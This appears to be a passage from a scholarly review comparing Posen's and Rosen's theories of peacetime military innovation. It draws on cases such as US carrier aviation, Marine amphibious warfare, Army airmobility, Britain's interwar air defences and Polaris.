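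### The navy that had carriers first

Britain began well ahead in carrier aviation. It had used aircraft from ships throughout the First World War, and in late 1917 it sent the United States the design of its first purpose-built carrier. But in April 1918 the government merged the Royal Navy's air service with the Army's to form the Royal Air Force, and most of the navy's experienced aviators transferred to the new service.

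RAF officers advanced by believing in strategic bombing, the idea that bombers could win a war by attacking the enemy's homeland, and flying over the sea seldom led to quick promotion. From 1924 many pilots on British carriers were naval officers who also held RAF rank, but this did little for their naval careers, and van Tol judges that there were better ways to the top of the navy than aviation. According to van Tol, anyone who might have become a British Moffett in the 1920s was in the RAF. The Admiralty did not regain full control of its aircraft until 1939.

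The Royal Navy later had at least one senior champion of carriers, Reginald Henderson, who became its first Rear-Admiral, Aircraft Carriers in 1931 and afterwards took charge of its shipbuilding. He could get carriers built, but he had no group of rising aviators to command them and argue for a larger role. His career somewhat supports Rosen's view that sponsorship has limited effect without a promotion pathway.

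Still, the comparison cannot show that careers made the difference, because much else differed too. British carriers were early designs that the navy could not afford to replace, and their limits shaped which aircraft it bought and what its officers thought aircraft could do. The RAF opposed enlarging the carriers' capacity, since more aircraft for the navy meant fewer for itself. British officers also had more experience of war at sea, which had led them to conclude that aircraft should find the enemy fleet and correct the battleships' fire. Van Tol thinks they were so sure of this that they hardly questioned it. The Americans also had a stronger tradition of trying out ideas at their war college, which many future admirals attended, while British officers did not much want to be posted to theirs.

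The British failure was also partial. In November 1940, 21 obsolescent biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto and put three battleships out of action. But the Royal Navy by then lacked large numbers of modern aircraft and the habit of using carriers as its main striking force.

### Landings, helicopters and a president's order

Amphibious warfare in the US Marine Corps followed a similar course. Once the United States had possessions across the Pacific, its fleet would need bases on the way to any war there, and troops might have to capture them. Many foreign officers thought the Allied disaster at Gallipoli in 1915 showed that landings against a defended coast were hopeless. The Marines could also have kept to the small wars in the Caribbean and Central America, which already fully occupied them. In 1921 Major Earl Ellis wrote a plan for seizing Japanese-held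 islands, with the support of his commandant, John Lejeune. Ellis was eccentric and drank heavily, but unlike Mitchell he made his case to his own superiors.

General John Russell did for the Marines roughly what Moffett had done for the aviators. He proposed the Fleet Marine Force, which the Corps set up in 1933 as a permanent body of troops whose regular job was landing operations. Staff and students at the Marine schools in Quantico wrote a manual for these operations, published in 1934. That year Russell became commandant, and Congress let the Corps promote by selection instead of seniority, so it could advance officers who were good at the new work and retire some who were not. The Marines had been preparing in an organised way for nearly nine years when they landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942.

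In Rosen's third successful case, the US Army learned to carry infantry into battle by helicopter, a practice known as airmobility. Growing firepower, above all nuclear weapons, had made it dangerous to mass troops, so units would have to spread out and come together quickly. General James Gavin, a celebrated paratroop commander of the Second World War, argued in 1954 that the Army needed a new kind of cavalry that could fly. Soon afterwards, Hamilton Howze, who had come from the cavalry, became the Army's first director of aviation. The Army began teaching selected senior officers to fly, much as the Navy had done, so that aviation units could have senior officers without waiting for lieutenants to rise through the ranks. It formed a test division in 1963 and sent the 1st Cavalry Division to Vietnam as an airmobile division in 1965.

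President Kennedy's attempt to make the same army take up counterinsurgency, or fighting guerrillas among a civilian population, was much less successful. Kennedy understood the problem Rosen describes, because he set up a high-level committee to oversee the effort and made it known that he wanted experience of this kind of war to count in promotion to general. But Army boards continued to favour officers who had commanded American units, and a year spent advising a South Vietnamese battalion looked like a career detour. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff until 1962, believed that any good soldier could handle guerrillas, so he had no reason to change what he rewarded.

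Rosen treats Kennedy's push for counterinsurgency as strong evidence that presidential pressure cannot replace an internal pathway. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Kennedy was in office for under three years. Airmobility took eleven years to get from Gavin's argument to a division in Vietnam, even with respected insiders behind it. An admired general who began promoting counterinsurgency specialists in 1961 would also have had little to show by 1963. The case does establish that few Army leaders shared Kennedy's theory of victory, and that he found no equivalent of Moffett or Howze who did.

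### How much did civilians contribute?

Congress created the bureau that gave aviators an institutional home, and it passed the law that reserved command of carriers for them. Van Tol names these two acts as the source of the aviators' career path, something Rosen says civilians cannot provide.

Rosen replies that civilians helped along a change that naval officers had already started. This is a fair description of what happened. Naval officers had wanted an aviation bureau, and the Morrow Board's recommendations were close to what Moffett was seeking. The law also specified only who could command a carrier. Boards of admirals still decided whether to promote carrier captains to admiral, and they could have refused. But the reply is weaker as an argument that the legislation was unnecessary. Battleship officers held most of the senior posts in the 1920s, and without the law they could have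 given the new ships to their own protégés whenever Moffett lost an argument.

Mitchell's campaign is also a problem for Rosen's explanation. Van Tol judges that pressure from Mitchell and his supporters in Congress pushed the Navy to turn its ideas into working capabilities by the mid-1920s. Mitchell wanted a single air force that would take over naval aircraft, as the RAF had done. Admirals with little interest in aviation therefore had a reason to support Moffett, since a Navy that neglected its aviators might lose them. Even if Mitchell failed as a reformer, the threat he posed may have helped Moffett a great deal. This resembles Posen's later suggestion that services change to head off intervention. It is difficult to say how much the admirals would have supported Moffett without that threat.

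The Washington naval treaty of 1922 helped by accident. It forbade the Navy to finish *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battle cruisers, so the Navy completed them as carriers. The diplomats were trying to prevent an arms race, not to promote naval air power, but the Navy ended up with two very large carriers at a time when, van Tol suggests, it might otherwise have spent its money on battleships.

Robert McNamara's part in airmobility fits Rosen's explanation better. In April 1962 McNamara, then secretary of defense, told the Army that its aviation plans were too cautious and ordered a new study. He also suggested who should conduct it, and the resulting board, led by Howze, recommended airmobile divisions within months. Army aviators in the Pentagon had helped draft McNamara's memoranda, and the officers he named, including Howze, were already committed to the idea, so this was less of a civilian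 intervention than it looks from outside. Gavin had begun arguing for airmobility eight years earlier. McNamara probably sped up the change by several years, and he could do so because the Army already had trained pilots, a worked-out concept and a few generals who believed in it.

Hyman Rickover's career in the postwar Navy is the most serious difficulty for Rosen's claim about civilians. Rickover, an engineering captain who led the development of nuclear submarines, had made so many enemies that selection boards twice refused to promote him to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire in 1953. His supporters in Congress objected, the Senate held up the Navy's other promotions, and the secretary of the navy convened a new board with instructions that practically required it to choose him. Rickover stayed for almost thirty more years. He personally interviewed the officers who wanted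 to serve in nuclear ships, and many of those he accepted rose to high rank.

In Rickover's case, civilians did overrule the promotion system on behalf of a maverick, and the change lasted because he then controlled entry to a career that led to the top of the Navy. The case counts against Rosen's view of who can open a promotion pathway but supports his view that one is necessary. It is also a rare case. Congress had to fight hard over a single officer, and it could point to working reactors, while few advocates of an untried way of fighting have such evidence. Rosen also argues that the RAF had laid much of the groundwork for British air defence before ministers intervened, which directly challenges Posen's best case.

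### Few countries and few failures

Rosen took nearly all his evidence from the United States and Britain in the twentieth century, and he warned that his explanation might not apply to armed services with very different cultures, such as those of the Soviet Union or Japan. Japan is still a useful case because its navy was the first to group its carriers into a single striking force, in April 1941. That December it sent six of them against Pearl Harbor, while the Americans were still mostly operating theirs singly.

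The Japanese case is similar in some ways. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto was a gunnery officer who moved into aviation in mid-career, commanded a carrier in the late 1920s and became naval aviation's most influential sponsor. But Chuichi Nagumo, who led the force to Pearl Harbor, was a torpedo specialist who got the job largely through seniority. Japan evidently could use carriers in a new way without first putting aviators in its highest sea commands. The innovation also did not happen strictly in peacetime, because Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and its naval aircraft had fought there. The case at least suggests that a strong sponsor and skilled junior officers can sometimes achieve a great deal before the top ranks turn over.

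A larger problem is that Rosen's peacetime failures are cases in which a service did not innovate, like the Army with counterinsurgency. He acknowledged that he had found no clear American example of a bad innovation, in which a service successfully changed how it fought and was worse off for it. This is encouraging if his search was thorough, but it could also result from how he chose his cases. To count as a success, a change has to pass through the whole chain over many years, and by then a service will have dropped many of its worst ideas.

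The Army's "pentomic" division of the 1950s may be an example. General Maxwell Taylor, the chief of staff and another admired paratroop commander, reorganised the infantry division into five self-contained battle groups that could spread out on a nuclear battlefield. He had the standing that Rosen requires and was responding to the same change in the security environment as Gavin. The new divisions proved hard to control and too weak for conventional fighting, and the Army abandoned them in the early 1960s. Rosen could reasonably answer that this was a reorganisation and never created a new kind of officer. But the case does show that a respected general can read the security environment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

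The bomber officers of the Army Air Corps created a new kind of officer. Their theory of victory was clear: formations of heavy bombers would fight their way to an enemy's industries without fighter escort. They taught it in their own school to the people who would lead the air war. Murray observes that little of this could be proved before combat, and that by the time war came the doctrine had become dogma, so airmen had to learn the same lessons several times and many died as a result. Much of what the bomber officers had built was valuable, including the bomber force itself. The mistake about escorts persisted partly because the officers who believed it had reached senior rank together, as one would expect from Rosen's explanation. In peacetime, a promotion pathway rewards officers for mastering a theory of victory whether or not the theory is right.

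## Who built Britain's air defences before 1940?

Posen and Rosen both cite Britain's pre-war air defences as evidence for their accounts, so this case is the most direct way to compare them. In the Battle of Britain, in the summer and autumn of 1940, the Royal Air Force (RAF) denied Germany the control of the air it needed for an invasion. The RAF had worked out its method of defence almost entirely in peacetime, while most of its leaders believed the best defence was to bomb the enemy.

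In Posen's account, ministers imposed a defensive strategy on an RAF that wanted bombers. They started the development of radar in 1934, when "almost nothing of any use had been done," and gave fighters priority in 1937. Posen treats Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led the fighter force from 1936, as the maverick who made the new strategy work. Rosen dates the work on air defences from 1923 and thinks the RAF's leaders supported it from then on. Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?* describes both accounts and reaches a view much closer to Rosen's.

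The defences of 1940 depended on moving information quickly. *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991) includes a talk by the aviation writer Derek Wood that follows a single raid through the system. Radar stations on the coast detected the bombers as they gathered over France and reported their range, position and height to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Staff reconciled conflicting reports into one track and passed it to the operations rooms that controlled the squadrons. Radar did not cover the land, so some 30,000 observers followed the raid once it crossed the coast. A controller steered fighters towards it by radio until their leader could see the enemy. Squadrons could therefore wait on the ground instead of wearing themselves out on patrol.

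Britain's air defence system combined a reporting network, a single commander, fast fighters and radar. Scholars can disagree so much about who built it largely because these parts had different origins.

### The London defences of 1917–18

On 13 June 1917, German Gotha bombers attacked London in daylight, killing 162 people and injuring 432. After a public outcry, the War Cabinet asked Prime Minister David Lloyd George and the South African general Jan Smuts to examine air defence. Eight days later they recommended putting London's fighters and ground defences under one commander. Major General Edward Ashmore, an artilleryman and pilot, got the job. He placed a belt of guns 25 miles east of the city with fighters behind it, and improved the telephone lines between his observers and his operations room. According to Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain*, a report could eventually reach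 headquarters within a minute, and fighters could take off within another five.

Ministers started this change after a crisis, and an officer worked out how to carry it out. Ministers also created the RAF the following year, to defend London and to bomb Germany. How well Ashmore's defences worked is uncertain. Alexander credits them with turning back two raids in August 1917, after which the Gothas came at night. Alexander also notes that the night raids stopped after the defenders shot down six bombers in May 1918. Basil Collier (1957) is less impressed in *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the British official history. He says the defenders succeeded against about one in twenty of the aircraft that came within their reach, and that the final system of central control arrived only after the raids had ended.

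The government then dismantled nearly all of it. Collier writes that by the end of 1920 no guns or searchlights were in place to defend London, and no fighter squadron was assigned specifically to home defence. Ashmore stayed in the army and kept his expertise, and the War Office stored much of the equipment.

### Seventeen squadrons out of fifty-two

Sir Hugh Trenchard, the RAF's professional head, had strong reason to want responsibility for air defence, which then belonged to the War Office, because in 1921 officials and politicians were asking whether a separate air force was an extravagance. He proposed that the RAF take over main responsibility for defending Britain, including against invasion by sea. He soon had to drop the naval part, but the former prime minister Arthur Balfour, who was examining the question for the government, took up the rest. Balfour was alarmed to learn that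 France had a striking force of about 300 bombers and 300 fighters, while the nearest British equivalent had fewer than 40 aircraft.

Hardly anyone expected a war with France, and the government was budgeting on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. Ministers measured Britain's defences against French strength because they needed some standard. In August 1922 they approved a home defence force of 23 squadrons, and in June 1923 they raised it to 52. They also paid for the force and could easily have stopped it, since Andrew Bonar Law, prime minister for part of this time, had been inclined to abolish the RAF.

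Neither Posen nor Rosen explains these years well. Posen would expect ministers to leave a service alone when the danger was this remote. Rosen would look for a respected senior officer with a new theory of victory, but Trenchard's theory was about bombers, and he used home defence partly as an argument for getting them.

Officers nevertheless did the detailed work on fighters. Between 1922 and early 1923, Air Commodore John Steel of the RAF and Colonel William Bartholomew of the War Office drew up a plan for the 23-squadron force. They started from Ashmore's system and laid out a fighting zone fifteen miles deep, curving around London from Cambridgeshire to Salisbury Plain. They set it well back from the coast so that fighters would have time to climb while observers tracked incoming bombers. They also asked for 264 guns and 672 searchlights, which the War Office had in store but could not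 yet man.

Trenchard reopened the question of numbers in July 1923, when he had to divide up the 52 squadrons. He wanted 39 of bombers and 13 of fighters. He thought the right method was to decide what the attack required and give the defence whatever was left. He compared air war to football, in which a side that only guards its own goal cannot win. His four air vice-marshals in Britain proposed 14, 16, 19 and 20 fighter squadrons, and he settled on 17, almost exactly their average. Jordan, who names a different group of dissenters, writes that Trenchard's way of running the RAF allowed subordinates to outvote him. "Outvoted" may be too strong, since bombers still made up two-thirds of the force. But Trenchard could presumably have insisted on 13, and Alexander's account of the meetings includes no minister pressing him for more fighters.

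The RAF also formed its fighter squadrons relatively quickly, because they were easier to man and equip. Half of the first eighteen squadrons flew fighters and half flew bombers. In 1924 another joint committee, which included Ashmore, proposed an Observer Corps and a new command to direct the whole defence. The RAF set up that command, Air Defence of Great Britain, in 1925.

### What the RAF learned from its exercises

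The RAF regularly tested the system with its own bombers as the enemy. In 1927 the defenders intercepted half the raids, doing well in clear weather and badly when the bombers could hide in cloud. In 1928 only nine of 57 daylight raids got past them. In 1931, fighters that waited on the ground until controllers sent them up intercepted 83 per cent of the daylight raids on London and 46 per cent of the night raids.

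These figures show how often the fighters found the bombers, not how many bombers the RAF would have stopped in a war. The exercises could not show how frightened crews would behave or how an enemy would adapt. The attackers also flew British aircraft of the day, although this did not always help the defenders, since the fast Fairey Fox bomber outran their fighters. Still, the exercises were a good test of whether reports reached the right people in time, and they are fairly strong evidence against the claim that the RAF had done almost nothing useful before 1934.

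The same exercises showed that as bombers became faster, observers on the coast could no longer give enough warning. The RAF tried sound mirrors, concrete structures, some 200 feet long, that collected the noise of distant engines. In the 1934 exercises the mirrors located every raid on the areas they covered, but at such varying distances that fighters sometimes had too little time to take off. Air Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, who then headed Air Defence of Great Britain, had already called for a review of the ten-year-old scheme in 1933 because warning times were too short.

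Governments continued to control the pace. They slowed the programme after the Locarno treaties of 1925 eased tensions in Europe, and again before the disarmament conference of 1932. By then the RAF had 42 of the planned 52 squadrons, only 13 of which flew fighters. It had a working method of air defence but too few aircraft to protect more than London and part of southern England.

### Ministers, scientists and radar

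Posen has much better evidence from 1934. Germany had walked out of the disarmament talks, and a committee of officials and service chiefs was deciding how Britain should rearm. Two of its civilian members, Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office and Warren Fisher of the Treasury, wanted 25 more squadrons to protect the south-east and the Midlands. The service chiefs resisted. Sir Edward Ellington, the chief of the air staff, thought the existing fighter defences adequate and wrote in February that he would not agree to add to them at the expense of bombers until the RAF had all 52 squadrons.

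Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, overruled them. He cut the total cost of the committee's programme by about 30 per cent but nearly doubled the RAF's part of it. The Cabinet's new plan raised the number of fighter squadrons from 13 to 28. It still included 41 bomber squadrons, and Chamberlain wanted to deter Germany cheaply as well as to protect London. But ministers had clearly wanted more fighters than the head of the RAF did, and the plan included them.

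The Cabinet also ordered the RAF and the War Office to turn the defences towards Germany. Brooke-Popham led the work and had already held a conference to reconsider air defence from first principles. In January 1935 his committee recommended a continuous defended zone from Portsmouth, around London and up to the river Tees. Ministers could hardly have designed this zone themselves, though they could have refused to pay for it, and at first they approved only part of it.

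Scientists and officials were the civilians who mattered most to radar. A. P. Rowe, an assistant in the Air Ministry's research directorate, looked through its files in 1934, concluded that nobody had worked with scientists on early warning, and recommended a scientific committee. The chemist Henry Tizard became its chairman. Alexander thinks Rowe exaggerated, because Tizard had visited Brooke-Popham's headquarters that October to discuss "electrical" methods of warning, and the physicist Frederick Lindemann had advised on anti-aircraft defence in 1928. The committee first met on 28 January 1935. On 21 February it considered a paper by Robert Watson-Watt on detecting aircraft by radio, and five days later he demonstrated the idea near Daventry.

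Civilians helped, but they did not intervene in Posen's sense. Rowe worked for the Air Ministry, and Tizard's committee advised it. Dowding, then in charge of the RAF's research, insisted on a practical demonstration before he would spend much money on radar. He could have stopped it or at least delayed it. Alexander describes the scientists' contribution as an evolution of work already under way, although with more urgency and greater effect.

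That description fits the control system better than it fits radar itself. Radar was new, and without it the defenders would have had far too little warning of the bombers of 1940. But its readings were often inaccurate and contradictory. David Zimmerman's *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* traces the RAF's methods for turning such reports into usable directions back to the First World War. Germany also had radar by 1939 but had not connected it to a comparable network for controlling fighters.

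### The experiments at Biggin Hill

In July 1936 Tizard asked the deputy chief of the air staff for a trial to test whether controllers could guide fighters to a bomber if they learned its approximate position ten minutes before it reached the coast. Sholto Douglas, a staff officer at the Air Ministry, found the aircraft and approved the funding, and the experiments began in August at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent. Campbell, in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*, credits Douglas with instigating them, although by her own account the idea was Tizard's. She is Douglas's daughter, but she quotes the letters between the people involved.

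The controllers had no radar in the first months, so they practised with the kind of information they expected it to supply. When bombers flew a straight course from a known point, the fighters intercepted them in 26 of 28 runs. Interception became much harder once the bombers could turn at will, because someone had to calculate a new course for the fighters after each turn. The station commander, Wing Commander E. O. Grenfell, devised a way of judging the course by eye that was quick enough to use. By April 1937, in 17 of 20 experiments, controllers had brought fighters to within three miles of a bomber that was changing height, speed and course.

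Dowding complained in 1936 that the Air Ministry had told him too little about the experiments, and in December 1937 that it was bypassing his headquarters. Historians often call the whole arrangement the "Dowding system," but he was arguing with other officers about who controlled one of its most important parts. The experiments needed a civilian to ask the question, a staff officer to provide the means and a station commander to find a practical answer, while politicians seem to have had little to do with them.

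### Fighter Command and the decision of 1937

The RAF created separate commands for its fighters and bombers in 1936. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* describes Fighter Command as the foundation of the innovation and Dowding as an unorthodox thinker whom the RAF had passed over for its top post. Being passed over did disappoint him, but his career was not typical of a maverick. He had run the RAF's research for six years before it gave him Fighter Command, one of its main commands, and he had reached high rank without a political patron. Some of the tools he used also predated these appointments. Work on a radio method of locating friendly fighters, for example, began in 1928.

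The 1937 decision to favour fighters fits Posen's theory best. Chamberlain, by then prime minister, doubted that Britain could afford to match Germany's bombers. He had a minister, Sir Thomas Inskip, review defence spending, and Inskip recommended building fighters before heavy bombers. Many in the RAF disliked this but could not prevent it, because the Cabinet controlled the money. In 1938 the government reduced bomber production and increased fighter production.

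Inskip's reasons were mostly economic. Fighters were cheaper and quicker to build, and he thought Britain would do better in a long war if its industry survived the opening attack. The historian Malcolm Smith calls the decision a gamble that Fighter Command's condition at the time did not justify. Ministers seem to have made the right choice without being able to know that the defences would be ready. They were choosing between aircraft that already existed or were on order, since the Air Ministry had drawn up its requirements for the Hurricane and the Spitfire by 1935. If the Air Staff had won the argument, Dowding would probably have had the same kind of system in 1940, but with fewer squadrons.

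### Was the development continuous?

Alexander argues that Britain built effective air defences because government strategy matched RAF expertise. Successive governments wanted to protect London, avoid sending a large army to Europe and use Britain's industrial strength, while the RAF had kept enough air defence specialists to make a defensive strategy workable. This explanation is more convincing than crediting either group alone, but it makes their relationship sound smoother than it was. In 1934 and 1937, the Cabinet agreed with the RAF's air defence officers rather than its leadership. Alexander, a serving group captain writing in the RAF's journal, may also be somewhat inclined to think well of his service.

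The historian John Ferris argues that the RAF developed air defence continuously from 1923, drawing on the lessons of 1917–18. In his view, Britain's defences were the best in the world by 1934, and Britain won the Battle of Britain easily. Gray (2014), in *Dowding and the British strategy of air defense 1936–1940*, reads Ferris's work as showing that Fighter Command did about as well as one could reasonably have expected.

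The claim of continuity from 1923 holds up well, as long as it allows for the slow years. The term "walk-over" is harder to accept. Air defence exercises around the time of the Munich crisis in 1938 went badly, and Fighter Command entered the Battle of Britain with rigid formations that suited attacks on unescorted bombers but not combat with other fighters. It also had no effective defence against night bombing until 1941. Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, who flew in the battle, recalled at the symposium that Probert and Cox edited that he had once written a staff college exercise about it. When the usual factors in the exercise showed that the Germans must win, his superior told him to "fudge it."

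The RAF's development of fighter defence also doesn't quite fit Rosen's chain of innovation. Officers who had worked on it did reach high rank, but they moved back and forth between fighters and bombers. Steel, who had helped design the 1923 plan and asked for the most fighters, went on to lead Bomber Command. The RAF had no separate promotion path for air defence specialists, and its chiefs themselves favoured bombing. The case supports Rosen's view that officers can innovate before ministers demand it, but gives much less support to his explanation of how.

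### The choice of a starting date

Scholars date the case according to what they think the innovation was. Cortes's *Strategy of the Boffins* begins with the investment in radar in 1935, and so gives scientists ("boffins" in British slang) a leading part. NDU Press (2019) also takes the chain of coastal radar stations as its case study in innovation. In The Strategy Bridge's account, work on air defence began in earnest only after the political decisions of the late 1930s. Rosen starts with the expansion of 1923 and finds officers working on air defence. Gray goes back to an early observer organisation in 1915.

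Who gets the credit depends largely on the year in which an account begins. One that begins in 1934 describes ministers demanding fighters from a reluctant chief of the air staff, but omits the previous eleven years, in which his officers had learned to use them. Starting in 1923 includes those years but still treats Ashmore's system as background. The best starting point is probably 1917, when observers, telephones, guns and fighters first came under one commander, because every later version of the system kept that arrangement.

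If the account starts in 1917, the case is hard to use as evidence of learning without a crisis, because the system began as a wartime adaptation after bombers had killed many people in London and shown that the existing defences were inadequate. Rosen's supporters cannot easily avoid this problem by starting later, because their evidence of continuity consists largely of what the RAF remembered from the raids. Starting in 1934 would exclude the raids, but it would also leave out the earlier work that made the later decisions effective.

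Viewed over a longer period, much of the peacetime work also looks like reform. The RAF was using faster aircraft and earlier warning to get better at a task that British forces had already accepted during the war. Radar changed the fighting a good deal by letting fighters meet bombers near the coast or over the sea, but controllers had been directing fighters from the ground for years. The case is therefore weak evidence that a military can invent a new way of fighting without a shock, but quite strong evidence that officers can preserve what they learned from one, rebuild defences after a government has scrapped most of them, and improve them for almost two decades without another.

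### A debate with very few cases

Posen compared three countries, so a different reading of one changes a third of his evidence. France did little to reform its doctrine despite a visible threat, and the German army had developed most of its ideas before Hitler intervened. If British officers had also done much of the work on air defence before 1934, Posen has no case in which civilians imposed a new way of fighting that the military had not already begun to develop. Rosen's argument is weakened less if Posen is right about Britain, because Rosen still has the American cases, but those come from a single country with unusually similar institutions.

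Dividing the British case into smaller decisions makes the history clearer but does not solve this problem. Officers were mainly responsible for the 1923 plan and the number of fighter squadrons that year, and ministers for the 1934 expansion and the 1937 priority for fighters. The four decisions are not independent tests. Inskip's choice to prioritize fighters in 1937 made sense only because the RAF had a system for using them, which it had partly because ministers had funded it since 1923.

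Scholars also know that Britain won in 1940. *Strategy Without Slide-Rule* (Powers, 1976) describes the early history of British air defence as misdirection and delusion, because the RAF downgraded the fighter and expected too much of bombing. Alexander and Jordan use much of the same history to explain a victory. Both accounts have some support, since bombers had two-thirds of the squadrons and the defenders intercepted most of the daylight raids in the later exercises. Had Germany won, historians would probably have written much more about Trenchard's football match and much less about the air vice-marshals who persuaded him to accept four more squadrons.

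Detailed history can rule out the most extreme claims, even with so few cases. The RAF was already working on air defence before ministers intervened, but its leaders would have bought fewer fighters if ministers had left them alone. These cases are too few, however, to estimate how often a military needs outside pressure to change in peacetime. To estimate that, a researcher would have to take one service over several decades, list every serious proposal to change how it fought, including those that failed, and decide who was behind each one before looking at how it turned out.

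## What else has been found to make militaries change in peacetime?

Posen credited ministers with starting changes in doctrine, and Rosen credited senior officers. Other researchers have asked what leads either group to act, and have suggested a rival's plans, the way a government divides control of its forces, competition for money, or beliefs that officers hardly notice they hold. They have also studied more armed forces, including the Soviet army and the US Marine Corps, which helps with the shortage of cases.

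Adam Grissom's four schools are a rough way to sort this work. As Griffin describes them, one school studies relations between civilians and soldiers and has Posen's work at its centre, and another, which includes Rosen's work, studies competition between branches of a single service. The other two study rivalry between services and the influence of culture. The schools overlap. Griffin places Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986), a history of the US Army's pentomic years, under rivalry between services, whereas *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) cites it for rivalry within one. Both readings are reasonable, since officers whose service is losing a budget fight usually start arguing with each other about what to do.

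### Officers who study the enemy's doctrine

In *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), the political scientist Kimberly Zisk examined how Soviet planners reacted to three changes in Western doctrine between the 1960s and the 1980s. The earliest bears most directly on Posen's argument. Around 1960, Soviet planners assumed that any war with NATO would become nuclear almost at once, and Nikita Khrushchev wanted to rely on missiles and cut the army. The Kennedy administration then began to move towards "flexible response," a plan to resist a Soviet attack with conventional forces for as long as possible before using nuclear weapons. Soviet officers who followed the American debate realised that a war might begin with conventional fighting, for which their army was not ready. They pressed for stronger conventional forces while Khrushchev was still in power, and Soviet doctrine moved further in their direction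 after his colleagues removed him in 1964.

Posen expected officers to resist change because it brings uncertainty. Zisk argues that the same dislike of uncertainty can lead them to support change, because a familiar doctrine is no longer safe once the enemy has changed its own. Soviet officers saw this without suffering a defeat, and even though Khrushchev wanted something else. But they also had a selfish reason to expect a conventional war, since it would require the large army that he was cutting. In Zisk's account, political leaders also influenced the details of the Soviet response, as did a growing number of civilian defence analysts late in the Cold War.

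Her finding partly conflicts with that of Rosen, who saw little connection between innovation and good intelligence about likely opponents. The findings may differ because NATO governments argued about their doctrine in public, which made it unusually easy to follow.

### United and divided governments

Deborah Avant, in *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994), compared the British army in the Boer War and in Malaya with the US Army in Vietnam. The British adjusted to fighting guerrillas more readily than the Americans, and she attributed the difference to how civilians in each country supervise officers. A British Cabinet with a majority in Parliament controls funding and senior appointments, so officers can usually tell what their superiors want and expect some reward for doing it. American officers answer to a president and to Congress, who often disagree, and can use the support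 of one to resist the other.

This helps explain why Kennedy failed to get the Army to take up counterinsurgency. Congress was content to pay for an army that prepared to fight in Europe, so Army leaders lost little by disappointing him.

Avant's evidence comes from wars in progress, so it bears only indirectly on peacetime. It does add a condition that Posen left out: the civilians who intervene have to agree with one another. But a united government will not necessarily get a better military. The British government, for example, might not have kept naval aircraft under the RAF for so long if it had been divided.

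Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) also gives civilians a large part, but these civilians were thinking mainly about domestic politics. Many on the French left feared that a professional army might turn against the republic, and they preferred conscripts who served briefly. In 1928 the French parliament reduced military service to one year. French officers were convinced that men with so little training could fight only defensively and under close control, so they adopted the methodical battle. Kier argues that this doctrine required both the law and the officers' belief. Officers in another army might have thought that short-service soldiers could attack, and the same law would have had a different effect.

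This contradicts Posen's view that French civilians had left the army alone. Kier's explanation is weaker after 1935, when France returned to two years' service but the army kept much the same doctrine. By then, though, officers had been planning and training around that doctrine for years.

Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their attempt to forecast innovation because they doubted it could predict much. Their doubt is fair if "culture" only means whatever a military turned out to do. Kier's version is easier to test because she named a specific belief, which historians can look for in what officers wrote before the war. But such a belief helps more to explain which changes officers will consider than when they will start.

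### Polaris and the contest for the nuclear mission

In the mid-1950s, the US Air Force received the largest share of the defence budget, mainly because it would deliver most of the country's nuclear weapons. In 1955 a panel of scientists advising President Eisenhower suggested putting ballistic missiles at sea. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the new chief of naval operations, backed a Special Projects Office to build such a missile, although many admirals worried that the missile would take money from ships. The office first worked with the Army on Jupiter, a missile whose liquid fuel would have been dangerous in a submarine. It left that project at the end of 1956 to develop the solid-fuelled Polaris, and the first submarine to carry Polaris went on patrol in November 1960.

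In *The Polaris System Development* (1972), Harvey Sapolsky attributed much of the Polaris programme's success to its managers' skill in bureaucratic politics. The managers became famous for PERT, a computerised planning method that he thought did more to keep outsiders from interfering than to guide the engineers.

Owen Cote's 1996 MIT dissertation, which focused on doctrine, describes how rivalry with the Air Force gave Navy officers a reason to develop a nuclear strategy that the Air Force did not want to propose. The Air Force planned to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which required many weapons and gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. Navy officers could argue that submarines would survive a surprise attack, so a fairly small number of missiles aimed at cities would be enough to deter one.

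When military services compete, politicians who cannot judge a doctrine for themselves can listen to experts from two services criticise each other's doctrines. This partly makes up for the politicians' lack of expertise, a problem that Posen relied on maverick officers to solve.

No American defeat prompted Polaris, although the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 brought the programme more money and urgency. Civilians were essential because they controlled the budget the services were competing for. Burke was close to Rosen's ideal of a respected senior sponsor. The rivalry between the services gave civilians an alternative to choose and Burke an argument to use on reluctant admirals.

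Services can also change to compete with one another rather than to prepare for war. The pentomic division helped the Army claim a role on the nuclear battlefield, but Gallo doubts that the Army could have fought with it after hundreds of nuclear explosions. Rivalry is not always necessary for change. Gallo finds that cooperation with the Air Force shaped the Army's Active Defense and AirLand Battle doctrines more than competition did.

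### Small groups with a protector

Benjamin Jensen's *Forging the Sword* (2016) explains these two doctrines differently. It argues that new Army doctrine comes from "incubators," small groups that work outside the normal hierarchy, and spreads through "advocacy networks," loose alliances of officers and civilian officials who promote it. General DePuy, for example, was dissatisfied with a draft from the Army's staff college, so he had a few trusted officers, who became known as the "Boathouse Gang," write much of the 1976 Active Defense manual. They worked quickly, but many officers outside the group disliked the result. DePuy's successor, Donn Starry, consulted more widely before AirLand Battle appeared in 1982, and that doctrine lasted longer.

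Moffett's Bureau of Aeronautics and the Special Projects Office were incubators of a sort, and both had the kind of senior protector Rosen described. But AirLand Battle took much less time than Rosen's cases. Starry took over Training and Doctrine Command in 1977 and had a new doctrine within five years, without waiting for a generation of officers to retire. Tank and artillery officers kept their careers under AirLand Battle, so it threatened them less than the aircraft carrier threatened battleship captains. A force may be able to change how its existing branches fight much faster than it can build a new branch.

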